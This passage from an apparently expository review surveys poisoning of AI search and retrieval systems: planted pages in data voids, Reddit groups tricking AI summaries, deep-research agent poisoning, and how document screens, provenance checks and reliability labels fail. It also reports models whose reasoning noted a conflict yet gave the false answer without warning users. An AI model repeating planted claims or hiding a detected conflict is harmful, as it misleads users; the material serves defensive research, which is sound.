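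The chatbots cited state-run and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines linked to them. Harm requires a model both to retrieve propaganda and to repeat it, and in many cases the model had presumably read the propaganda and rejected it. Claude was a partial exception, since such sites appeared more often in the replies where it failed to debunk the story.

A reply that includes a caution can still mislead. When the researchers asked Meta AI about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The caution that no official source confirmed the figures appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

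### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that more reliable text existed about one set of questions than the other. A search for an invented term returns the planted page and perhaps a few irrelevant ones, so the model reads nothing that contradicts the claim. For the monastery, the model could read reports of who had fired the shells. RAG Security Bench showed the same effect in fixed collections when researchers added passages supporting the correct answer.

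However, the headline figures exaggerate the contrast. About a quarter of the chatbots' replies in NPR's test fell short of a debunk. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, 22% of all replies repeated planted content without expressing doubt, or 30% if we exclude the pages that search engines had to find on their own. The gap is then small, and the two teams tested different products and scored them differently. Guerra and colleagues say a fair comparison between data voids and well-covered subjects would need a separate experiment. Tests that vary the question but keep the products and scoring the same provide better evidence for the explanation.

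In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) compare data voids with mass publication as explanations for why chatbots repeat pro-Kremlin false claims. The Pravda network is a group of Kremlin-linked websites that translate and republish pro-Kremlin stories in bulk. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers, and argued that Russia was flooding the web to influence AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, and that it mixed claims the chatbots had repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation.

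Volume alone does not seem to get Pravda pages cited in answers to all kinds of questions about the network's favourite themes. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and from Bern. Of the 416 replies, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answered narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, which mainstream journalists have covered thoroughly.

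This supports the data-void explanation for when Pravda pages appear, though 28 of the 34 citations came from Copilot. Data voids explain the false answers less well. Only 21 replies (5%) supported a false claim, and only four of those used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. Those errors may have come from other sources, or the model may have made them up, which Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out.

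Lawfare gives more weight to repetition. In its account, a false story first spreads across many fringe sites and then into the wider web, and AI systems reinforce it by summarising this material. Both explanations can be true, since repeated stories can fill a gap in coverage before reliable outlets respond. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

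### A void on a well-covered subject

A data void can exist for a claim even when it concerns one of the most written-about people in the world. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI summary stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group of roughly 45,000 members who post absurd falsehoods in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the summary cited a false article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo corrected the answer and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature.

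Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* calls WKNA49 an official news channel. This is doubtful, because WKNA49's article has Robert F. Kennedy Jr. recommending a bite from Vance as a source of something like superpowers. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that the summary appeared when users asked whether the president was dead. If so, there was plenty of material on the subject as a whole. But ordinary news about a living president rarely states that he is alive, and no serious outlet had a reason to publish an article denying that he had rabies, so the joke had little competition on that specific claim.

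Reddit told AdNews that it took no action against the group because "it is clearly satire". A person who opened the WKNA49 article would probably have noticed the joke too, but the summary repeated the claim in a neutral tone, which removed the best clue that it was false. The choice of model may have contributed. DuckDuckGo's AI features use other companies' models, including small ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 nano (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*).

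The distinction between a subject and a claim also helps reconcile the data-void explanation with a result that seems to contradict it. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied assistants that run many searches and write a long report. The Cornell Tech team asked 176 questions on 11 topics, including investments, antivirus software and restaurants. Pages with content from ordinary users, such as Reddit threads, made up 17–23% of the pages that three open systems retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages kept coming up for differently worded questions, so one misleading comment could affect many answers.

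To measure the effect without changing the live web, the team altered search results before they reached the three open systems, adding a short recommendation for something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. When the search returned the altered excerpt from a single page, 38–51% of reports mentioned the invented name. When the systems instead read whole Reddit threads, in which the planted text made up at most 4% of the words, 30–53% of reports mentioned it. In another test with 460 questions about risky supplements, one altered page led the reports to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

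Many people have written about restaurants near Austin, but none of them has written that this one doesn't exist. A question about the best restaurant also has no settled answer that other pages could support. The percentages may not apply to a simpler system that searches only once, because each extra search gives the planted text another chance to appear.

For an operator, the number of pages on a subject is therefore a poor guide to safety. The number of independent pages that address the particular claim matters more, and in a void there may be only one. Guerra and colleagues point out that this weakens two common defences. Filters for suspicious documents struggle because the planted page looks ordinary, and methods that compare sources have little to compare it with.

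### How often people ask such questions

None of these teams measured how often ordinary users ask a question whose answer a planted page can dominate. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did study popular searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sending Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI summary appeared for 13.7% of all queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The sites that the summaries cited were more credible than those on the first page of results, although nearly 30% of the cited sites didn't appear on that page.

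This is reassuring about popular subjects, but trending subjects attract many publishers and so are unlikely to be voids. Even on these subjects, the cited pages didn't support 11% of the 98,020 claims the researchers checked. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages, and the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other 7%. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false. These errors can occur without an attacker, so an operator who finds a wrong answer can't assume that somebody planted it.

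The companies that run these services have the records needed to estimate how often users ask about data voids. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that these companies publish aggregate data on how people use their chatbots.

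## Screening documents before the model reads them

An operator can screen out planted pages before the model reads them. Some screens check the whole collection in advance, and others check only the passages fetched for each question.

In published tests, the best screens catch more than 90% of planted passages, but many of the papers don't report how often the screen removes clean ones. Poisoned passages are also probably far rarer in ordinary traffic than in those tests, so nearly all the passages a screen flags in ordinary use could be clean.

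### Signals within a single passage

The simplest screens look for improbable wording. A small language model estimates how probable each word is given the words before it, and the screen averages the negative logarithms over the passage R:

f(R) = −(1/|R|) Σ log p(rᵢ | r₀, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Here |R| is the number of words and rᵢ is the word at position i. A high score, often called high perplexity, means the wording was hard to predict. Screening by this score works on garbled text, but an attacker can have a language model write the passage. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, point out that such text is often more fluent than genuine web pages.

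A second approach looks for differences within a passage. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, observed that planted text tends to vary more in fluency from one part to another. Their screen, RAGuard, fetches 15 passages instead of 5, splits each in half and scores the halves separately. It flags a passage if the difference between the two scores is unusually large in either direction, if either half is unusually improbable, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. Each cutoff is set at the most extreme 2.5% of a sample of 1,000 passages from the collection. The first test has two cutoffs and the others have one each, so together they could flag up to 10% of clean passages.

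The model then receives the five best passages that remain. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues measured a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. On HotpotQA the rates were 5.9% and 9.9%.

Other screens use a reranker, a second network that reads the question and a passage together and judges relevance more accurately than the retriever. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a reranker's internal activity. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets of passages and located more than 88.4% of the suspicious passages, with a false-positive rate they describe as "very low". The defence replaces suspicious passages with others, so the model still gets the same amount of text.

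Detectors for hidden instructions are a poor substitute for any of these. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on six collections. PromptGuard caught nearly all the passages with plain hidden instructions, but it missed 36% of PoisonedRAG's passages and wrongly flagged 27.9% of clean documents. DataSentinel wrongly flagged only 0.4% of clean documents, but it missed 98% of PoisonedRAG's passages. Both detectors look for commands, but PoisonedRAG's passages state false facts instead.

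### Signals across a group of passages

Attackers often plant several passages for the same question, and these tend to be similar. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this similarity in the first stage of its defence, which sorts the fetched passages into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the passages' wording, to avoid removing clean passages that share a group with a planted one.

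RAGDefender, which Kim, Lee and Koo describe in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), works in a similar way. In their example, the system fetches four passages for the question "Where is the capital of France?" Three planted passages name Marseille, Strasbourg and Toulouse as the capital, and a genuine one describes Paris as the heart of France.

1. The screen first estimates how many passages are planted. It sorts the four into two groups by their vectors and picks out the most characteristic words, which are "capital", "France" and "city".
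2. It counts how many of these words each passage contains. The planted passages have three, two and three of them, and the genuine one has only "France".
3. Three passages contain more than half of the words, and three is more than half of the four passages. The screen therefore takes the size of the larger group, three, as its estimate.
4. It then compares every pair of passages. The planted ones have similarities of 0.28 to 0.33 with each other, but only 0.10 to 0.14 with the genuine one.
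5. Three passages form three pairs, so the screen takes the three most similar pairs and scores each passage by how often it appears in them and how similar those pairs are. The planted passages score 0.20 to 0.22 and the genuine one 0.03.
6. It removes the three passages with the highest scores, and the model reads only the one about Paris.

No step uses any knowledge of France. The screen removes the passages that agree most closely in wording, so it could presumably remove three genuine passages that repeat the same sentence. Kim and colleagues assume that the search fetches every planted passage and at least one genuine one. They report that the screen wrongly grouped genuine passages with planted ones in 0.54% of cases and lowered accuracy on clean collections by at most 2%. They also report that it behaved inconsistently with more than ten fetched passages. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*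 reports that RAGDefender cut the attack success rate on Google's Gemini from 89% to as low as 2% when planted passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one.

Screens that look for similar passages have little to detect when an attacker plants only one. Zhou and colleagues tested this case with the model Mistral Nemo 12B. The first stage of their defense, a screen of this kind, changed the attack success rate from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA, from 51% to 40% on Natural Questions and from 43% to 44% on MS-MARCO when used alone. They intended the second stage to handle single passages. It compares what the documents say with the model's own knowledge, and it reduced the rates to 11–13%.

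Some other screens have the opposite weakness and work poorly when an attacker plants several passages. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that measure the spread of retrieval scores among the fetched passages, and made the system decline to answer when the pattern looked unusual. On HotpotQA, two of these detectors each stopped 59 of 60 replies containing the attacker's answer when there was one planted passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five and the threshold was unchanged. On Natural Questions, they stopped about half with one planted passage and 1 of 92 with five. The detectors probably rely on a planted passage standing out from the clean ones around it, which doesn't happen when five similar planted passages are retrieved together.

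CleanBase, by Jin and colleagues, searches the whole collection for groups of similar documents before anyone asks a question. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only links with a similarity more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It then removes every set of three or more documents that are all linked to one another. On HotpotQA, this cut the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 97% to 6%. CleanBase adds no delay when users ask questions, but it can't check web pages that the system finds only during a search.

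An operator can also run several screens in series. Bin Munir and colleagues combine grouping, a check on how each passage is put together, and a language model that judges documents one at a time. Their system cut attack success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA, and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. It added about 12 milliseconds per question in its default mode, but 16 to 19 seconds when the language-model check ran every time. Accuracy on HotpotQA remained 16 points below its level without an attack because the system removed passages needed for questions that draw on several documents.

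### A giveaway in the test passages

Screening results depend on how researchers build their test passages. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, noticed that PoisonedRAG's published software gives every planted passage the same surface feature, unrelated to its false claim. A screen could score very well by detecting this feature yet fail to recognise other planted text.

They ran ten defences on four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, covering general knowledge, medicine, finance and law. Seven were published methods, and the other three were their own scorer set at different thresholds. For the general collection, they used the planted passages released with PoisonedRAG, first with the giveaway and then without it, changing nothing else. Removing it barely affected retrieval, and the system still fetched 93% of the planted passages for their intended questions.

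| Screen and its signal | False-positive rate aimed for | False-positive rate measured, average of four collections | Miss rate with the giveaway, general collection | Miss rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity: improbable wording | 1% | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| RAGuard: differences within a passage, similarity to the question | 10% | 9.8% | 19.1% | 76.3% |
| DRS: unusual direction of a passage's vector | 1% | 10.3% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
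| TrustRAG, first stage: similar group | none set | 24.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| RAGDefender: similar group | none set | 5.7% | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| Duplicate filter: near-identical text | none set | 3.9% | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Contradictions between passages | none set | 42.0% | 93.5% | 86.6% |
| Kumar and Sahaym's scorer, threshold 0.5 | none set | 2.1% | 1.5% | 11.8% |

RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, so most of its success against these passages came from the giveaway. Even 19.1% is five times the 3.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported for the same attack, although the two teams used different collections and software.

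TrustRAG and RAGDefender did much better because they detect similarity among planted passages, and the change didn't remove that similarity. It also comes from how PoisonedRAG works, which is to plant five passages for each question, so the test doesn't show how well these screens would work against a different attack.

TrustRAG had a low miss rate, but its first stage wrongly removed 24.4% of clean passages on average, from 1.4% in the medical collection to 66.5% in the financial one. Cheng and colleagues had also found that TrustRAG had high rates of wrongful removal, between 20% and 47%, on three collections that contained no poison.

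Kumar and Sahaym also ran TrustRAG's released code on sets of only five passages. All five passages were planted in 86 of the 100 sets, and TrustRAG removed every passage for 84 questions. This stops the attack but also removes the evidence needed to answer.

A review of 21 published evaluations of defences found that at least eight used test passages with the same giveaway, and five used passages with a different one, such as unusual length or repeated text. Two used passages with neither kind of giveaway, and the remaining six couldn't be classified from their papers and code. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used, which makes their miss rates hard to interpret.

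The study is small, with 40 test questions per collection. Kumar and Sahaym generated the planted text themselves from published templates, except for the general collection under PoisonedRAG, and they reimplemented most of the screens from published descriptions. An early draft greatly overstated the false-positive rate of DRS because their version of it had an error. However, their main comparison changes one feature of passages that other researchers wrote, and the released code of TrustRAG and RAGDefender gave results close to those of their own versions.

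### Why a good ranking can hide a useless threshold

Researchers often judge a screen by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working screen needs one to decide which documents to block.

Suppose clean passages score between 0 and 0.1, the planted passages in a test score about 0.95, and the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. The screen makes no mistakes on the test. Then someone plants another kind of passage, which scores 0.3. The AUROC is still 1 because these passages rank above every clean one, but the screen misses them all because they score below the threshold.

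Kumar and Sahaym's own scorer had a similar problem. When they removed a second giveaway from the planted medical passages, the scorer's AUROC was still 0.953, but its miss rate at the chosen threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. The share of planted passages reaching the model rose from 0% to 94%. With a new threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, the screen would have missed 32.1% of planted ones.

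They call this calibration collapse, and an operator can partly repair it by moving the threshold. In a closely related test, a threshold based on the scores of clean passages reduced the miss rate from 98.3% to 75.0% and raised the false-positive rate by about 1.5 percentage points. No threshold helps if the scores don't separate poisoned passages from clean ones. With both giveaways removed from the medical passages, the scorer's AUROC fell to 0.503, about the same as guessing.

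RAGuard mostly failed in this second way. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and even with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 79.6% of the planted ones.

An operator can directly control the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. Clean passages are plentiful, so the operator can choose a threshold that flags, say, 0.1% of them. Confirming that rate takes a large sample, since even 10,000 clean passages should produce only about ten false alarms. The miss rate depends on planted text the operator hasn't seen, and the rate measured on last year's attack may not predict the rate on next year's.

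### False alarms when poison is rare

Suppose a system answers a million questions and fetches ten passages for each, or 10 million in all. We assume that one passage in 10,000 is poisoned, or 1,000 in total, though nobody has measured the real rate. The screen misses 20% of poisoned passages and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones.

The screening step catches 800 of the 1,000 poisoned passages, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,999,000 clean ones, or about 500,000. Only about 0.16% of the flagged passages are poisoned.

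If screening wrongly removes 5% of clean passages and the errors are independent, a question with ten clean passages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of losing at least one. The table shows the same calculation for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned passages caught | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Clean passages wrongly flagged | about 500,000 | about 10,000 |
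| Share of flags that are right | 0.16% | 7.4% |
| Clean questions that lose at least one passage | 40% | 1% |

Even at the lower rate, more than nine in ten flags are wrong. The last column is optimistic, because a stricter threshold would normally miss more than 20% of the poisoned documents. But errors tend to cluster in practice. If the screen misjudges financial text, some questions will lose most of their passages while many others lose none, so fewer than 40% of questions would be affected, but more severely.

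This problem doesn't show up in test sets because they contain so much poison. If five of ten fetched passages are planted, the same screen, with the same error rates, catches four on average and wrongly flags a clean one in a quarter of cases, so about 94% of its flags are right.

Jin and colleagues used proportions closer to realistic ones, with 2.68 million clean documents and 500 planted ones in their version of Natural Questions. CleanBase caught about 450 of the planted documents. It also wrongly flagged 1.8% of the clean documents, or about 48,000, so fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged were planted.

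CleanBase argues that these losses hardly matter, because other documents usually contain the same information, and reports little effect on answer quality. This is plausible for an encyclopedia but less convincing for a company's own collection, where one page may be the only source for a rule. CleanBase also removes every document in a group of similar ones, so three near-identical copies of the shop's returns page could all disappear.

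The damage from false positives depends on how many of the fetched passages contain the answer. If only one of the ten does, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate removes that passage for 5% of questions, or 50,000 in the example, to catch 800 planted passages. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter removes it for 1,000 questions. Fetching spare passages, as RAGuard does, gives the model enough text but doesn't restore the passage that had the answer.

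Some recent screens still have false-positive rates near the upper end of this range. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports filtering out at least 95% of poisoned documents on average while removing at most 10% of clean ones. If a screen removed 10% of clean documents, about 65% of clean questions would lose at least one of their ten passages.

### Blocking, reviewing or down-ranking

An operator can block a flagged document, send it to a reviewer or lower its place in the ranking. The choice depends on p, the probability that the document is poisoned, and on the cost of each mistake. Let ρ be the cost of letting a poisoned document through, divided by the cost of blocking a clean one. Letting the document through then has an expected cost of pρ, and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Kumar and Sahaym use the standard rule that follows, which is to block when

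p ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ)

If missing a poisoned document does 20 times as much harm as blocking a clean one, the operator should block any document with at least a 4.8% chance of being poisoned. In the example with 5% false positives, the average flagged passage has only a 0.16% chance, so blocking all flagged passages is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 625 times as much harm as a wrongful block. With 0.1% false positives, 12.5 times as much harm is enough. A planted drug dose might justify a ratio of 625, but a planted comment about whether a shoe runs small wouldn't.

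The rule requires scores that work as true probabilities, and published tests give little help with choosing a threshold. In 12 of the 26 combinations of collection and attack that Kumar and Sahaym examined, a threshold of 0.5 and cost-based thresholds led to identical decisions on every passage, because the giveaways had pushed nearly all scores close to 0 or 1.

Review makes sense when it is uncertain whether a document is poisoned. Suppose the loss from letting a poisoned document through is 20 times the loss from blocking a clean one (ρ = 20), and the loss from a review is a fifth of the loss from blocking a clean one. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to let documents through below a 1% chance of poisoning, block them above 80%, and review the rest.

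There may be too many flags for people to review. At one minute each, the flags in the example would take about 8,300 hours to review at a 5% false positive rate and 180 hours at 0.1%. Review is also too slow for a customer waiting for an answer, so it suits documents entering a collection better than web pages found during a search. The reviewer needs a way to check whether the statement is true.

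If the screen wrongly flags a clean document, down-ranking it does less damage than removing it, because the system can still retrieve it when it finds nothing better. But the system can also still retrieve a planted document, especially in a data void, where few good documents cover the topic. Down-ranking therefore works best where many good documents exist and the risk is already lower. An operator can also leave the document in place and mark it as suspect, which relies on the model to use the mark properly.

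The operator also has to decide what happens when a screen fails or removes everything. Bin Munir and colleagues keep any document that their language-model check can't judge. If the screens remove every document, their system logs a warning and passes the original set to the model. This keeps the service running, but a fully rejected set may well consist mostly of planted passages. For questions about medicine or money, it would be safer to decline to answer.

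### Checking where a document came from

All the screens so far examine a document's text, so better-written poison is harder for them to catch. An origin check instead verifies who supplied the document and whether anyone has changed it since. In Patil's RAGShield, each document arrives with a signed record containing its source, the date and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. When the document enters the collection, software recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. It rejects documents with no signature or a forged one, however convincing the text is. Patil estimates that this takes about six milliseconds per document, or ten minutes for a collection of 100,000.

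In a test with 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions, origin checks alone stopped every attack by outsiders, including those with forged signatures. Insiders with valid signatures succeeded on 8% of questions, and on 11% when they adapted to the defence, the same rates as with no defence. Adding checks that compared new documents with trusted ones reduced both rates to zero.

Insiders who edited documents already in the collection succeeded on 17.5% of questions, even with every check in place. Patil suggests storing a hash of each approved version and checking later copies against it, which would reveal silent edits. The test was small and used simulated signatures, so it is better evidence of which attacks origin checks can stop than of exact success rates.

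Signing only some documents may help less than Patil claims. He argues that if a fraction p of documents have valid signatures, outsiders' success rate is at most (1 − p) times its undefended level. That limit is correctly zero when every document is signed, as long as nobody can forge or steal a signature. But if 10% of the collection can still be unsigned, an attacker may need only five passages in that part, since PoisonedRAG needed only five among millions. The success rate on a targeted question could then stay far above a tenth of its undefended level.

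Origin checks therefore suit closed collections, whose operator can list approved suppliers and refuse everything else. A search engine that refused unsigned pages would lose most of the web. For documents without signatures, Patil proposes a weaker check that confirms only that a page came from the web address it claims. He caps the trust value of these pages at 0.5. Attackers can pass this check by publishing on their own websites. Favouring established sites is an unreliable substitute because the planted pages in the Abu Dhabi experiment appeared most often when an established site hosted them.

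Tests can also make origin checks look better than they are. Kumar and Sahaym assigned the sources in their experiments themselves, so the source label alone identified every planted passage. They therefore don't count any result based on source trust as evidence of detection. An attacker who takes over an account with a long record of accurate pages would be much harder to identify.

Origin checks also can't catch a false statement from an approved source. Suppose an employee of the shoe shop enters 14 days instead of 30 on the returns page, by mistake or on purpose, and the responsible department signs it. The signature is valid, the hash matches the approved version, and the page is worded like any other help page.

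## Whether flagging a document stops it from shaping the answer

An operator can leave a suspicious document in the prompt with a warning and rely on the model to disregard it, instead of removing the document. False alarms would then do less damage, because the model could still read a clean page that the screen flagged by mistake.

In tests, warnings and reliability labels usually weaken a document's effect on the answer but rarely remove it. Withholding the documents from the part of the system that writes the answer works better. However, the best-documented design of this kind refuses about 40% of legitimate questions and often fails when several planted documents make the same claim.

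### Telling a model to ignore bad sources

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave language models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each document imitated a kind of source, such as the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, fan fiction or a rambling text with no author. The researchers labelled each document with its supposed source and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

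The models had three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document gave a slightly different answer. In the third, the model wrote a summary from a reliable and an unreliable document, each with a fact the other lacked. The table gives the error rates for the unattributed text, which the researchers paired with a New York Times-style article in the second and third tasks.

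| Model | Answered from the unattributed text alone | Failed to give the article's answer when the two conflicted | Used the unattributed text in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 17% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| o4-mini | nearly 100% | 6% | 31% |
| o3 | 100% | 5% | 42% |

In the second column, most models usually chose the article over the bad document, so they could tell the sources apart. When nothing contradicted the bad document, they mostly used it anyway. Nothing contradicts a planted page in a data void either, so an instruction to ignore bad sources probably helps least there.

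Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant model in two of the tasks, but it still used Reddit-style posts in 57–67% of its summaries. In one case, a fan-fiction story mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program". The model's reasoning included a warning that fan fiction isn't a factual source and that the story needed support from elsewhere. No other document supported it, but the summary still named the programme. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that such early warnings often lost their effect as the reasoning went on.

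The error rates in the middle column somewhat overstate the danger because they include answers of "I don't know". In a similar test with real news articles, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to give the right answer in 24% of cases but answered "I don't know" in 22%, so it rarely repeated the false fact. These models also date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers never gave them more than two relevant documents at a time.

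### Stating how reliable a source is

A screen that produces a suspicion score could pass it to the model as a label. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested how models respond to such labels. They asked 5,000 multiple-choice questions in five languages, first alone and then with a sentence saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to the wrong option.

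| Model | Source "correct 20% of the time" | Source "correct 50% of the time" | Source "correct 90% of the time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma almost always resisted the least reliable source, and GPT-5.4 changed few answers whatever the label. Qwen switched about as often for a source that was usually wrong as for one that was usually right. The smallest switching rates may be partly due to chance, because the researchers didn't report how often models switched to the same option without a source's claim.

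Attackers can also forge labels. When the sentence credited the wrong option to a subject expert, GPT-5.4 switched in 17% of cases, Claude and Qwen in 37%, and Gemma in 66%. An operator who uses labels should therefore generate them with software that ignores any credentials claimed in the document.

This test was easier than real retrieval in one respect, because the models had already answered correctly and the source gave no argument or evidence. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions, but rewrote the results to give a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. On average, 14 models gave the false answer 68% of the time, ranging from 41% for Gemini-3.7-flash to 83% for GPT-5.4-nano. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus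 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. Even on questions these four had answered correctly without searching, they gave the false answer 33–40% of the time.

These models had a search tool, but taking it away didn't help. When the researchers put false content directly in the prompt as retrieved context, six of the models averaged 83%, compared with 75% when they searched.

Yang and colleagues then labelled the false results as having "Low" reliability and told the six models to consider the label. The average rate fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%. The drop was 2 to 5 percentage points for five models, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 81% to 67%. About half of GPT-OSS-20B's drop may have had little to do with the warning, because a "High" label also lowered its rate to 75%. The models probably had few alternatives to the false answer, since the rewritten results no longer supported the true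 one.

Very small models can follow a source even when they have been told it is always wrong. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told two models with a few billion parameters that a predictor was correct 0% of the time and had picked a certain option. This implied that the option was wrong, but Qwen 3.5 2B chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 4 E2B chose it 73% of the time, both up from 49% with no hint.

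The researchers also put a professor's suggested answer in a mock retrieved passage, with and without a warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model shouldn't rely on it. They measured how much the passage changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the model picking the suggested answer. For Qwen, the average increase was 3.67 without the warning and 1.71 with it. If Qwen would otherwise pick an option 10% of the time, these increases would raise that to about 81% without the warning and 38% with it. The warning therefore reduced the passage's influence on Qwen but didn't eliminate it.

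Both models were less likely to choose an option when the professor said it was not the answer. An operator could therefore get better results by naming the false claim than by warning about its source, but only if the operator already knows which claim is false.

### Recognising a problem and repeating the claim anyway

A model's reasoning can show that it detected a conflict even when its final answer is false. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where they gave the false answer from the search results. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% of these cases for the smaller model and 59% for the larger, and contained the correct answer in 18% and 29%, respectively. For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, 63% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers included a warning to the user.

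Across the search test and a similar one with calculations, models warned the user in 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave most of these warnings, and without it the figure falls to 1.5%. Users can't rely on a reply's tone as a warning either. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, a 2026 paper, reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned correct answers in about 57% and 56% of cases when all the retrieved text was wrong, and that their confidence rose as the share of misleading text grew.

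The gap also appears when researchers first ask a model to judge the document. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five models rate the credibility of false notices, then gave them a user's request to act on each notice with simulated tools. Gemini-3.6-Flash carried out the harmful action for 27% of the notices it had rated untrustworthy. The rate was between 63% and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models, and 99% for Qwen3-14B. These results are only an analogy for a system without tools, because the user had asked for the action and a model may simply have been obeying. The rating step still helped, since harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when the researchers left it out.

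Stronger warnings can also make a model distrust good documents. When warned in advance, Gemini-3.6-Flash took harmful actions in response to 7% of false notices, down from 29%, but it completed only 48% of legitimate tasks, down from 89%. Yang and colleagues found a smaller trade-off when they told models to compare search results with what they already knew. The average rate of false answers fell from 75% to 68%, and accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94% to 91%. An instruction to verify conflicting results cut false answers to 70% without reducing accuracy, but it relies on further searches, which a system without tools can't make.

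### Keeping raw documents away from the writer

If a model can't be relied on to ignore a bad document, the system can keep the document from the model that writes the answer. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four components, each a language model with its own instructions and limited access.

1. The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into short structured claims. For example, "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes an entity (Coltsfoot), a relation (supports) and an object (sleep), along with a record of which document it came from.
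2. The auditor sees only these claims. It compares them across documents and gives each a risk score.
3. The gate reads the approved claims and decides whether they are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. The writer composes the answer from the approved claims. It never sees the documents or the rejected claims.

The auditor's score for a claim c is

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

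Influence, I, measures how much the answer would change without the claim. Support, S, is the share of other documents' claims about the same entity that agree with it. The system rejects a claim if R is above 0.65, approves it if R is 0.45 or below, and otherwise withholds it as uncertain.

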